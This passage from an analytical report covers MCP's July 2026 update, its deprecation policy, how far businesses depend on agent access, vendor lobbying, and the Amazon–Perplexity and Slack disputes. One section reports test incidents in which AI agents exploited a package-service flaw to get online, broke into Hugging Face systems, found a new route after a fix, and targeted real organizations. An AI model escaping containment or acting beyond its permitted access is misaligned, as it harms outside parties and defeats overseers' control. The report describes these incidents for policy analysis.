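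MCP's maintainers can still make large changes. In July 2026 they broke compatibility with earlier versions, and several large platforms supported the new version within days. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub had updated its server before the official release, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was ready on the first day. The foundation has an interest in promoting MCP, but the companies' own announcements support its account.

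These companies had their own reasons to hurry. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* says that sessions had become a serious obstacle when the company deployed MCP servers across its cloud. GitHub's server no longer has to write to a database when a client connects or read from it on every request. HTTPS, which offered most website owners no comparable saving, spread slowly, and a restriction that mainly protects people other than its adopters might spread just as slowly.

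However, the same release tightened authorization, so a company that upgraded to cut costs also got software written for the stricter rules. Maintainers could do this again by bundling a restriction that few companies would adopt for its own sake with changes that companies want.

The upgrade was also easier than removing the session might suggest. The main SDKs still work with older software, so most server developers didn't have to change anything to stay connected. Cloudflare's *MCP server portals support MCP 2026-07-28 specification* (2026) describes an intermediary that accepts requests in either format and falls back to the 2025 handshake when a server requires it. Two weeks after the release, Oracle (2026) recommended a similar "compatibility-first" approach to Java developers building MCP servers.

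Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* warns that a client supporting only the new version of MCP won't automatically work with a server supporting only an older one. Developers can avoid this problem by supporting both versions, but then a platform can announce support for the new version while most of its connections still use the old one.

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many older servers have moved. In the Model Context Protocol policy on removing features, the maintainers acknowledge that the project has no shared data on what people use. The available evidence is mostly from the first few days:

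- On release day, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products.
- Three days later, Zuplo's *MCP Inspector 2.0.0* (2026) listed that testing tool as the only client in the company's comparison that it had verified on the new version.

Dhamsania wrote in November that servers built in MCP's first year probably rely on outdated assumptions, but gave no figures. Researchers could repeat Zhou's survey to find out how many do, but they would need to change the method. Zhou's team identified servers by sending the handshake that the new version removed, so the same method would miss any server that no longer supports it.

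### What the twelve-month minimum protects and delays

MCP's maintainers used to remove features without a consistent timetable. In March 2025 they added a way to send several requests in one message, then removed it that June. The March version also replaced the original method of connecting to remote servers, but the old method was still in the specification 16 months later. Large companies complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

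Under the policy the maintainers adopted in 2026, they first mark a feature as deprecated, which tells developers to move away from it. They must then normally wait at least twelve months before removing it, which gives developers time to switch and SDK maintainers time to help them. A calendar company that pays for an MCP server can therefore normally expect at least a year's warning before a feature it uses is removed.

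The same rule keeps unsafe features in the specification for longer. The maintainers recommended a replacement for DCR in November 2025 and deprecated DCR in July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), they can remove it only in a version released on or after July 28, 2027, at least 20 months after the better method became available.

In an emergency, they can shorten the wait to 90 days. The vulnerability must have been exploited by attackers or have a published security advisory, and there must be no way to reduce the risk without removing the feature. The exception probably wouldn't cover the way local servers start, because application developers can add their own safeguards.

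The twelve-month rule doesn't delay every change. As Zuplo points out, the maintainers deleted the session and handshake without deprecating them first. They also introduced the new check on login services immediately, although it affects only software that adopts the July version.

The policy also governs only the specification. A calendar company can switch off DCR on its own server today, and Anthropic could stop Claude from using it. Even after the maintainers remove a feature, servers that use it keep running, and SDKs may still support the older versions that include it. The delay therefore matters most to people who want everyone to follow the same restriction, since a business willing to lose some connections can act sooner.

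Many protections don't need a new version of MCP. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) finds that better server design can address about half of the ten major MCP risks listed by OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance. Two others depend on gateways. The protocol limits fixes for the remaining three because instructions and ordinary data reach the model together. According to the paper, any major change to this would probably require a governing body for such protocols.

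Bucknall and colleagues attribute this kind of problem partly to the models, which attackers can trick much as they trick people. Companies update their models every few months, so the risk could change considerably while the protocol stays the same. Better models might reduce it, but a new model could also introduce weaknesses that MCP's maintainers hadn't planned for.

### Why tightening security differs from withdrawing access

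Bucknall and colleagues claim to have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that MCP already has one. Even if it does, the comparison with HTTPS is little help in judging how hard it is to disconnect an AI system. A site's owner could pay to adopt HTTPS and keep the site's visitors. Taking the site offline meant losing them, but the owner could do that without waiting for anyone else.

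Poor security can still make it harder to restrict access selectively. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of live remote servers offered their tools without authentication. If one AI system misuses such a server, the operator has no login to revoke and may have to add authentication or shut the server down for everyone. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed over 5,000 records from a company's customer database.

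Tighter security can also disconnect systems unintentionally. A login mismatch has already kept several assistants out of Microsoft's Azure DevOps server. If Claude stopped accepting servers that rely on DCR, a shop whose refund server hadn't moved to the new method would lose automatic refunds until someone upgraded the server.

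## Whether the protocol creates the dependence or only reflects it

If MCP disappeared overnight, the shop's assistant couldn't issue refunds in the morning, but a programmer might connect it to the payment company some other way by evening. Sceptics expect most businesses to recover this way, because they depend on access to the payment company and MCP is only one way to get it. Others argue that much of this access exists because of what companies have built around MCP, so not all of it would come back.

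### A thin layer over services that already existed

MCP standardizes the messages between an AI application and a server. The refund happens in the payment company's system, which usually has an application programming interface (API), the set of requests it accepts from other programs. The programmer Zechner (2025) argued that many MCP servers add little to existing tools. For example, GitHub's server repeats functions of GitHub's command-line program, which a person or an agent can use by typing commands.

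*From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examines the code of 114 official servers and traces each tool to the system it contacts. On 87 of the servers, every tool called the vendor's web API, and 80 of those servers did only routine work such as logging in, formatting the request and returning the answer. Removing such a server leaves the API available to any other program with a valid login.

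The sample favours the sceptics, though, because Mastouri's team kept only the 165 of 279 code repositories whose vendors publish documentation for a web API. The result therefore applies to companies that already had an API to wrap. The other 114 repositories might be harder to replace.

### Command lines, browsers and code

In February 2026 the software engineer Eric Holmes published a blog post called "MCP is dead. Long live the CLI" (command-line interface), and a long argument among programmers followed, according to the blogger stephenvantran (2026). Much of it was about the overhead of sending the model a description of every MCP tool with every request, as many agents do. Models can already use common command-line programs because of their training, and they can look up unfamiliar commands in a program's built-in help. In *MCP abstraction tax*, Poehnelt favours combining command lines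 with skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads only when it needs them.

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can work without MCP. Each agent had to find a reported problem in a GitHub project, patch a file, propose the change and count the files in a folder. The researchers inspected the project instead of relying on the agent's account. Two of the seven agent programs they used do not support MCP, and both finished every run in the main experiment.

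These two programs also cost 5 to 28 times less to run than the other five, but MCP was off for all seven, so the comparison doesn't measure MCP's effect on cost. When the researchers ran the same program and model with and without MCP, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as much text, and most of the differences were no larger than those between identical runs. The experiment does show that this task doesn't require MCP, but GitHub has a mature command-line program and some services don't.

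In another trial, the same team connected GitHub's MCP server in all 21 runs but left other routes open. Agents used the MCP tools exclusively in only six runs. In another six they did the whole task with typed commands, and in four they sent requests straight to GitHub's API. Telling the agents which route to use made little difference. Removing the login for the other route worked better, but in two of 17 MCP runs the agents still never called an MCP tool.

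The agent also needed a working login to get access through the protocol. In one setup, the researchers accidentally gave the MCP server a faulty credential. The agent still received the full list of tools and called them, but GitHub rejected every call.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared agents on 729 tasks in three business systems. The team works for ServiceNow, which makes one of those systems.

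| How the agent worked | Tasks completed, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Typed commands and code that called the API | 73–79% |
| A browser | 69–80% |
| MCP servers with ready-made tools | 33–39% |

The MCP agents did badly mainly because their tools were too narrow. When one agent had to order an iPad, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. A single general tool that could send any API request closed most of the gap. Bechard and colleagues therefore blame the servers they tested, not MCP.

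The browser agents also relied on MCP, because they controlled the browser through an MCP server. But Playwright, the browser-control software behind that server, also works without MCP, and Mastouri's team used Playwright directly to collect documentation.

These results suggest that discouraging MCP is a poor way to confine AI systems. In Mastouri's sample, official MCP servers offered 19% of the API operations that read data but only 7% of those that delete it. An agent that switches from the server to the API may therefore be able to do more, unless its login is equally restricted. A command line, like the general-purpose tools in Stein's data, is also hard to remove without losing useful work.

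Some proposed alternatives would keep MCP. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares an agent that calls MCP tools in the usual way with one that writes a program to call them. Both agents need MCP servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing* quotes Nick Cooper of OpenAI as saying of MCP and command lines, "You clearly want both."

### The falling cost of a new connector

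Many companies publish a machine-readable description of their API. Mastouri and colleagues wrote software that turns such a description into an MCP server and tried it on 77 APIs. Of 2,190 sample calls to the resulting tools, 76% worked without hand-written connecting code. Most failures came from faults that affected a whole API, such as a missing login method in its description. Automatic repairs to the descriptions raised the success rate to 94.2%.

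This software produces MCP servers from descriptions that older programs already turn into other kinds of connector. If something replaced MCP, programmers could probably adapt the method to it.

Agents can also learn an API as they work. Bechard's team let agents keep notes between tasks, and they recorded details such as the field names an API expects and mistakes to avoid. On ServiceNow, the notes cut the average cost of a task by 44% and raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. They made little difference on GitLab, which was already very familiar to the model. An agent that loses its MCP server might therefore be slow and expensive at first, then improve.

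Writing the code is only part of the job. A coding agent might write the shop's new connector in ten minutes, but the shop might then wait three weeks for the payment company to approve it. Somebody also has to check that the connector can't refund the same customer twice.

Connectors have also only recently become easy to rewrite. In Stein's data, signs of AI help were still rare among new MCP servers in January 2025. When many businesses first connected their assistants, the alternative to MCP was usually a connector that a person had to write. MCP may therefore have led businesses to make connections in 2025 that could now work without it. If the shop let its refund staff go because of such a connection, it would still be without them after replacing MCP.

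### What companies build around a shared format

The case for MCP's importance rests on complementary investments, which are worth more when used with the standard. A public registry makes sense when thousands of servers describe their tools in the same way, and so does a feature that lets a server display a map in several companies' chat windows. With scattered connectors instead of a standard, companies would have had much less reason to build either.

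Login systems may be the hardest of these investments to replace. Sean Lynch, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that MCP's real advantage over skills and command lines is keeping the login process out of the text the model reads. Lynch suggests that an ideal MCP might only handle logins for an API. Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, prefers command lines for an agent on a person's own computer, where that person has already signed in to everything. A company with 5,000 employees can't assume this, and may have spent months arranging the right permissions for each employee's assistant through MCP.

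A company's own command-line program can also be as unfamiliar to a model as a new MCP tool. chrlschn (2026), in *MCP is dead long live MCP*, points out that somebody still has to describe such a program to the agent, and the description adds back some of the text that using command lines is supposed to save.

The format can change how well a model works. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave models the same actions as either MCP-style tools or typed commands. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 20.1% with the tools and 56.7% with the commands. On simulated shopping, it scored slightly higher with the tools, 64.4% to 59.5%. A business that changes format would therefore have to retest its assistant, though the strongest current models, which Shi's team didn't test, may be less sensitive.

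If MCP disappeared, companies would probably lose only part of each investment:

| Investment | What would go | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Registries | Listings that clients can use automatically | The services and their documentation |
| Login systems | Registrations and permissions set up for MCP | User accounts and the companies' login services |
| Product designs | Features that need an MCP client | The same functions on the service's own site |
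| Model training | Practice with MCP's tool descriptions | General skill with tools and command lines |
| Staff skills | Knowledge of MCP's SDKs and settings | Knowledge of the business and its services |

Most of these losses are the switching costs described in economists' models of lock-in. They would slow the move to a replacement, but access would end permanently only where nobody thought a replacement was worth building.

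The protocol is most likely to create the dependence when a service is small. Suppose a flour wholesaler has 40 bakeries as customers, and between them they use ten different AI assistants. Ten custom connectors for 40 customers would rarely pay for themselves, but one MCP server might, and some bakeries might then let their assistants do all the ordering. The shared format would have created that dependence. A payment company with a million customers would probably have built the ten connectors anyway. MCP could therefore be responsible for a large share of connections but a much smaller share of the most important ones.

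### Less lock-in to one AI company

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that open protocols such as MCP protect users from AI monopolies. They fear that AI companies will lock people in by keeping their context, meaning the conversations, files and other information that make an assistant useful. With MCP, any compatible application can use any compatible service, so users can change models more easily.

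Moure and colleagues mention that Anthropic temporarily cut off direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding application that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was set to buy. An application in that position loses less if its tools also work with other companies' models.

The shop can therefore do without any single AI company, but it still needs some AI system that can reach the payment company, just as a household with ten electricity companies to choose from still needs electricity. Because no one AI company can take that access away, the shop may reorganize more of its work around it. The shop can then become more dependent on access even though it is less locked in to any one supplier.

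Interchangeable models also weaken restrictions that only one AI company imposes. If Anthropic stopped Claude from issuing refunds, the shop could switch to another model, but switching wouldn't help if the payment company refused requests from AI systems.

Moure and colleagues want to limit that power to refuse. They note that Reddit, Twitter and Meta have closed their APIs or started charging for access, and that Slack has restricted access to its API. They propose that major platforms guarantee authorized AI applications "read" access to users' data and "write" access to act for them, such as by sending emails or scheduling meetings. One precedent is the European Union's rule that banks must give licensed companies access to account data and payments.

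The proposal's safeguards include accreditation for developers and narrow permissions that expire. Users could still refuse consent. But a platform would have less freedom to withdraw access on its own, and businesses might rely more heavily on guaranteed access.

An open protocol may not prevent lock-in to one AI company. The Social Science Research Council's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Google now offer to run the whole agent on their own servers, where their own tools can respond faster than outside MCP servers. A developer who accepts may have to learn a new agent library and new tools to leave. MCP would still work, but the developer would depend on one company as well as on outside access.

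### The access that mattered in July 2026

In two incidents in July 2026, agents acted against outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Neither organization's public account attributes the incident to MCP or A2A.

During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents had no direct internet access, but got online by exploiting a flaw in an internal service that let them install software packages.

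At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents targeted real people and organizations while trying to complete a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) makes clear that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a closed environment. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes this test from those that Anthropic and Meta had connected to the internet by accident. He says the failure common to all of them was a lack of monitoring.

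The models still needed other software to carry out their commands, so in a broad sense they used tools. But they reached outsiders through general network access, and removing every MCP server would have left that access in place. This is good evidence that dangerous access doesn't require a shared tool protocol. It is weaker evidence about ordinary offices, where an assistant might do more harm through a payment or email tool than through an open network connection.

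The restrictions that followed mainly affected networks and research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes more isolated test environments and tighter internet controls. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned such run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring monitoring whenever models above a certain capability use tools in this training or in tests.

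OpenAI had already tried a narrower fix. In early July it removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service, but agents found another way to get online through the rebuilt version.

AISI ended all the test runs within an hour of the first alert. It is now adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to its cybersecurity tests, and staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

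OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. These came from disconnection, not from lock-in to a tool protocol. But both organizations were restricting their own experiments, with no customers waiting for refunds, so their speed doesn't show that a business could act as quickly.

### Tests that would separate the two views

A publisher sometimes withdraws an MCP server while the service behind it stays open. If the sceptics are right, agents' requests to the service should fall and then recover as users switch to another server, the API or a browser. If the format matters more, many users will do the work by hand or give it up. The service's operator could see which happens if its logs distinguish agents from people. Closing the service itself wouldn't be a useful test, because the work should stop on either view.

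A business could also run its own trial. It would switch off MCP while leaving other routes open, then on another occasion switch off all outside access, and compare the losses:

protocol's share of the loss = work lost without MCP ÷ work lost without any outside access.

Suppose the shop normally issues 100 refunds a day, and its remaining staff can issue 20 when the assistant has no access. Losing all access therefore means 80 fewer refunds a day. On the first day without MCP, the shop issues 40 refunds, 60 fewer than normal, so the protocol's share is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. Two weeks later, a new connector has raised the total to 96, and the share is 4 ÷ 80 = 5%. The sceptics would expect a fall like this. If the share were still 50% after three months, they would be wrong about this shop.

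The shop would have to record which route the assistant used before and during the trial, because Alier Forment and colleagues found that an agent with an MCP server may do its work through the command line instead.

Companies that abandon MCP could provide further evidence. stephenvantran reports that the chief technology officer of Perplexity, an AI search company, announced on stage that the company was dropping MCP. The account is second-hand and doesn't include what happened to the company's connections. If its products still reached as many outside services a year later, MCP would have been replaceable for Perplexity.

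Finding out whether MCP caused access to grow requires comparing services that have an MCP server with similar ones that have only an API. Suppose agents' share of requests rises from 2% to 12% in the first group and from 2% to 8% in the second. MCP would then seem to account for four of the first group's ten percentage points of growth. But companies may publish MCP servers because they already expect many agents, in which case the comparison would overstate MCP's effect.

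The comparison would be fairer if it used delays unrelated to demand, such as the one caused by the login mismatch at Microsoft's Azure DevOps server. Microsoft could check how many users of the excluded assistants connected their agents to Azure DevOps another way and how many waited.

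## Where tool builders and software vendors stand on restricting access

Many companies now earn money from agents' access to outside services, whether or not MCP created that access. Some sell connectors or host MCP servers, and others win customers because agents can use their products. If a government or an AI company tried to restrict this access, these businesses could organize to stop it, adding political opposition to the other difficulties of disconnecting. So far they have tried to shape restrictions more than to prevent them, and several have themselves blocked other companies' agents.

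### How access could create its own defenders

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one. Suppose a ban on a risky kind of payment tool would save 50 million shoppers $2 each in fraud and cost 20 connector companies $3 million each. The ban would prevent $100 million of losses at a cost of $60 million. No shopper would campaign for an afternoon to save $2, especially since the ban would protect them whether or not they helped. But a single connector company could spend $1 million fighting the ban and still be $2 million better off if it won.

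Olson also argued that large groups organize more easily when membership brings a benefit that outsiders don't get. People may join an association for its services, and the association can then lobby as a sideline. The AAIF could develop this way. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), members can shape new standards and work together on open-source software. If somebody threatened their access, they would already have an organization they could use to respond.

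The political scientist Paul Pierson studied how policies create their own supporters. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had so much trouble cutting social programmes. Part of his answer was that the programmes had produced large groups of recipients, with organizations to speak for them, and that people react more strongly to losing a benefit than to gaining one. Thatcher had more success cutting Britain's earnings-related state pension, which began only in 1978, because few people had built up much entitlement.

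MCP can create supporters in much the way a government programme does. A company that hires staff and signs contracts because agents can reach its service has a stake in keeping that access. The British pension suggests that such support takes time to build, and MCP is only two years old. Tool companies also compete with one another, unlike pensioners, who mostly want the same thing. A restriction that ruins one connector company may send its customers to another.

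### What each group could lose or gain

The effects of a restriction depend on how a company makes its money. These are the likely effects on six groups:

| Group | Remove one tool | Approved tools only | Read but not act | No outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector start-ups | The tool's maker loses; its rivals gain | Approved companies gain; the rest lose customers | Lose tools that make changes | Lose their business |
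| Cloud hosts | Little change | Can sell hosting for approved tools | Lose some traffic | Lose one line of business |
| Gateway sellers | Can sell the means of blocking it | Gain customers | Gain customers | Have no calls left to filter |
| Established software vendors | Little change, unless the tool is theirs | Gain if they control the list | Lose orders and updates made by agents | Lose agents' use, though people may return |
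| AI companies | Little change | Products do less, but they may control the list | Agents can research but not finish tasks | Lose most agent products |
| Business users | Pay for a replacement | Wait for approvals but run fewer risks | Staff take over the actions | Lose the work or pay staff to do it |

Gateway sellers benefit from any restriction on access short of a complete one. The company behind FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog to promote Horizon, its "MCP governance platform". Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, depends more directly on agents' access. Microsoft sells both access and control through its Foundry platform. It credits MCP with letting Foundry grow from dozens of integrations to thousands, and Foundry also lets customers manage the tools centrally.

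A read-only rule would also affect established vendors differently. Agents make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries, and because a query only reads data, Honeycomb could keep most of that business. Resend, a service that developers use to send email, passed one million MCP calls in a single month, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The rule would stop agents from sending email, which is the main thing Resend's customers pay for.

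The foundation also reports that tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August. It doesn't give the January level, so the figure shows how fast OpenAI's stake is growing but not how large it is.

By August 13, 2026, the AAIF had 247 members. The 57 that had joined in the previous three months included Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo. Banks and payment companies already know how to lobby, so they could defend agents' access more effectively than a small connector start-up. But 21 of the 57 joined as associate members, a tier that includes Stanford University, CERN and the Center for Democracy & Technology, so the membership isn't a single commercial bloc. Joining a standards body also doesn't commit any member to opposing regulation.

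### What companies told NIST

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, with responses due by March 9 (Federal Register 2026). Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 comments. Wallsten and Lam (2026) summarized the responses in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and considered over 80 of them substantive.

Most companies accepted that agents need limits. They most often recommended giving each agent only the permissions it needs, isolating it from other systems and supervising it while it runs. Several companies, including Perplexity, argued that a model's own refusals aren't enough, so software outside the model should also enforce rules. Amazon, which was then suing Perplexity over its shopping agent, also supported constraints on agents, saying they make agents easier to use.

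CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, accepted versions of several restrictions. It recommended catalogues of pre-approved actions and said that an agent whose job is to read reports should not be able to change or delete them. It also wanted people to confirm financial transfers and other consequential actions, and to have clear authority to stop an agent. But it opposed requiring approval for every action, which would use up much of the time an agent saves.

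The trade groups mainly objected to compulsory, detailed rules. CCIA wanted the government to specify safety outcomes and leave the methods to industry. TechNet, another technology trade group, warned that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place". Two banking associations asked for voluntary guidance that didn't prescribe a single method. The Frontier Model Forum, which large AI companies support, also welcomed voluntary guidelines in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

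Some companies asked for restrictions they could help supply. Okta, which sells login systems, wanted each agent to have its own digital identity. Other such companies wanted credentials that can be revoked at machine speed. These measures would make it easier to disconnect a single agent and would also bring the companies customers.

Wallsten and Lam expect the company whose identity design becomes the standard to gain a lasting advantage, since everyone else would have to build to it. They see little immediate danger of one company writing the rules for its own benefit, because the comments came from many kinds of business and no part of the market is concentrated enough for that. Only ACT, an association of app developers, directly warned that rules designed around the largest companies could shut out small ones.

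The comments therefore show strong commercial interest but little organized opposition to restricting what agents can reach. This is only weak evidence of how companies would react to a serious threat, because NIST can't impose regulations and it asked how to secure agents, not whether to disconnect them. A company that supports minimum permissions could still fight a ban on payment tools.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use it when judging whether a company has been negligent, and they expect insurers and government buyers to adopt it too. Companies that asked for guidance may therefore have accepted more restriction than its voluntary status implies.

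US lobbying disclosures can't settle the question either. They list the issues a company lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but the law doesn't require the company to state its position. A filing that mentions AI agents could come from a company that wants fewer restrictions or from one that sells gateways.

### Protests over lost access

The clearest precedent for a developer revolt predates MCP and began in April 2023, when Reddit announced that it would start charging for its API, which outside apps had used for free. Christian Selig, the developer of Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, estimated that the new prices would cost him about $20 million a year. In June, volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities to the public for two days, and some stayed closed longer. Reddit exempted some apps for people with disabilities but kept its prices, and Apollo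 shut down at the end of the month.

The Reddit moderators had more power than most tool builders would, because they could close part of the site, and they still lost. But Reddit expected to make money from the change and didn't answer to voters, so a government that proposed to cut agents' access might give way to a protest of the same size.

AI companies have faced smaller protests. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Developers complained online, but they could still use Claude through the pay-per-use API. Like the Reddit protest, this dispute was largely about the price of access, so it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a restriction meant to prevent harm.

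### Slack's limits on outside apps

Software vendors also restrict access, often when that access would help a rival. Breunig, in *The Drawbridges Go Up*, predicts that this will limit what MCP can connect, because many platforms have their own AI that they want customers to use. He compares MCP with the open APIs of the 2000s. Enthusiasm for those faded once a few platforms had won. In 2012, for example, Twitter limited outside apps to 100,000 users each, and later cut them off altogether.

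Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, could restrict access well before MCP. Its terms (Slack, 2022) prohibited developers from using its API to compete with it and allowed it to end their access without cause or notice. In May 2025 Slack added two limits. The first slows how quickly newly created commercial apps can read conversations unless Slack has approved them for its marketplace (Slack, *Rate limits*). The second, a change to the terms, banned exporting messages in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes of them, and using them in large language models, according to the National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025).

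These limits hurt companies such as Glean, which builds a searchable index of a business's documents and messages. The Star's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports* (2025) says Glean told customers the change would make it harder to use their own data with their chosen AI platform. Salesforce said it was strengthening safeguards on how others store and use the data. Both claims could be true, since every extra copy of a company's messages is another place from which they can leak, and Slack was also preparing its own search interface. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) promoted that interface to marketplace developers as a basis for new AI features.

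Slack largely exempted its own customers from the restrictions. Five days after the limits took effect, Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) confirmed that apps businesses had already built for themselves would keep their old limits. In October, Slack (2025) specified that its terms for the new search interface applied only to third parties. These exemptions left start-ups with most of the losses and gave Slack's paying customers less reason to protest.

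Dust, a start-up that builds AI agents for businesses, responded by redesigning its connection and working with Slack to get a marketplace listing. A listing would restore faster access, but Slack's marketplace terms banned bulk indexing and company-wide search. A small company that needs a platform's approval has a strong reason to cooperate, even if it dislikes the rules.

### Amazon's fight with shopping agents

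Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly accessing customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store.

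On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the result depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the customer's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers tell the assistant what to do next.
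4. The assistant does it in the customer's browser.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable. But they left open claims under other laws, and the result might differ for an agent that contacted Amazon directly from its maker's servers.

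The court rejected another request from Amazon on September 10. A ban "would impair consumer choice", according to the August opinion quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

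The case is ongoing. At a November 20 hearing, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

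Amazon has begun blocking other agents before a final ruling. The day before it filed the amended complaint, it started blocking Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched that month. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them. The block can stop agents that Amazon recognizes, but its earlier technical measures failed to keep Comet out.

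Amazon has commercial as well as security reasons to restrict these agents. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that Amazon builds its own shopping tools, and that other companies' agents could send buyers to competing stores. People still use agents mostly to research products, so blocking them costs Amazon little for now, but Amazon could lose sales if many customers came to buy through agents. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company was talking to the makers of shopping agents about an arrangement that would suit everyone.

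Amazon limits agents' access to its own store, but its cloud division sells a platform for running MCP servers, so Amazon profits from agents' access to other companies' services. Cloudflare also both supports and restricts automated access. It hosts MCP servers, but in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies, unless a site's owner allows them (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, *Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026).

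Support for agents' access also comes from outside the tool business. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should have the same access rights as the person it represents, and that websites should limit how fast it works instead of blocking it. A campaign against restrictions could therefore appeal to users' rights, which would probably attract more public support than an appeal to protect a start-up's revenue.

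### What vendors would resist, accept or demand

Companies' interests and their behaviour so far suggest these responses:

| Restriction | Likely response from vendors |
|---|---|
| Remove a compromised tool | Most would accept it, and the tool's competitors might welcome it |
| Give agents their own credentials and minimum permissions | Most would accept it, and companies that sell identity systems or gateways would demand it |
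| Allow only approved tools | Companies would demand it if they control the list and resist it if a competitor does |
| Require human approval | Most would accept it for large payments and resist it for every action |
| Block a rival's agents | Platforms would demand the right to do so; the rival would resist |
| Make all agents read-only | Most would resist, especially companies whose customers use agents to send, buy or change things |
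| Cut all outside access | Almost every group would resist |

The last two predictions are the least certain, because they are based on what companies stand to lose and no government has tested them with a serious proposal. A complete cut is the only restriction that would give gateway sellers, connector start-ups and AI companies the same reason to object. Narrower restrictions divide them, so a government seeking to limit payments by agents could probably find allies in the industry.

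Established platforms would probably also resist a rule that forced them to admit agents. Moure and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed access would take away platforms' power to disconnect AI systems, which Slack and Amazon have used, and would give start-ups such as Glean and Perplexity much of what they want.

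## Registries, marketplaces and hosts as places to remove a tool

Slack and Amazon can shut agents out because they run the services that the agents try to use. People use registries and marketplaces earlier, to find tools. Whoever runs a registry or marketplace can remove a tool's listing, and most new users will then never find it. But people who already have the tool can usually keep using it, unless their AI application, the tool's host or the service behind it also blocks it.

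### From publication to removal

Suppose the calendar company wants other companies' assistants to find its MCP server. It can publish an entry in the official MCP Registry, which is still in preview. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the company must first prove, through GitHub or its own web domain, that it controls the name it is publishing under. The entry holds a description, a version number and the software's location, but not the software itself. The location is a package name on a site such as npm for a local server, or a web address for a remote one.

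Other catalogues then copy the entry. The MCP Registry documentation suggests that they fetch changes about once an hour and store their own copies. When a user picks the calendar server from any of these catalogues, an AI application downloads the package or saves the address. It can then usually start or call the server without checking the catalogue again.

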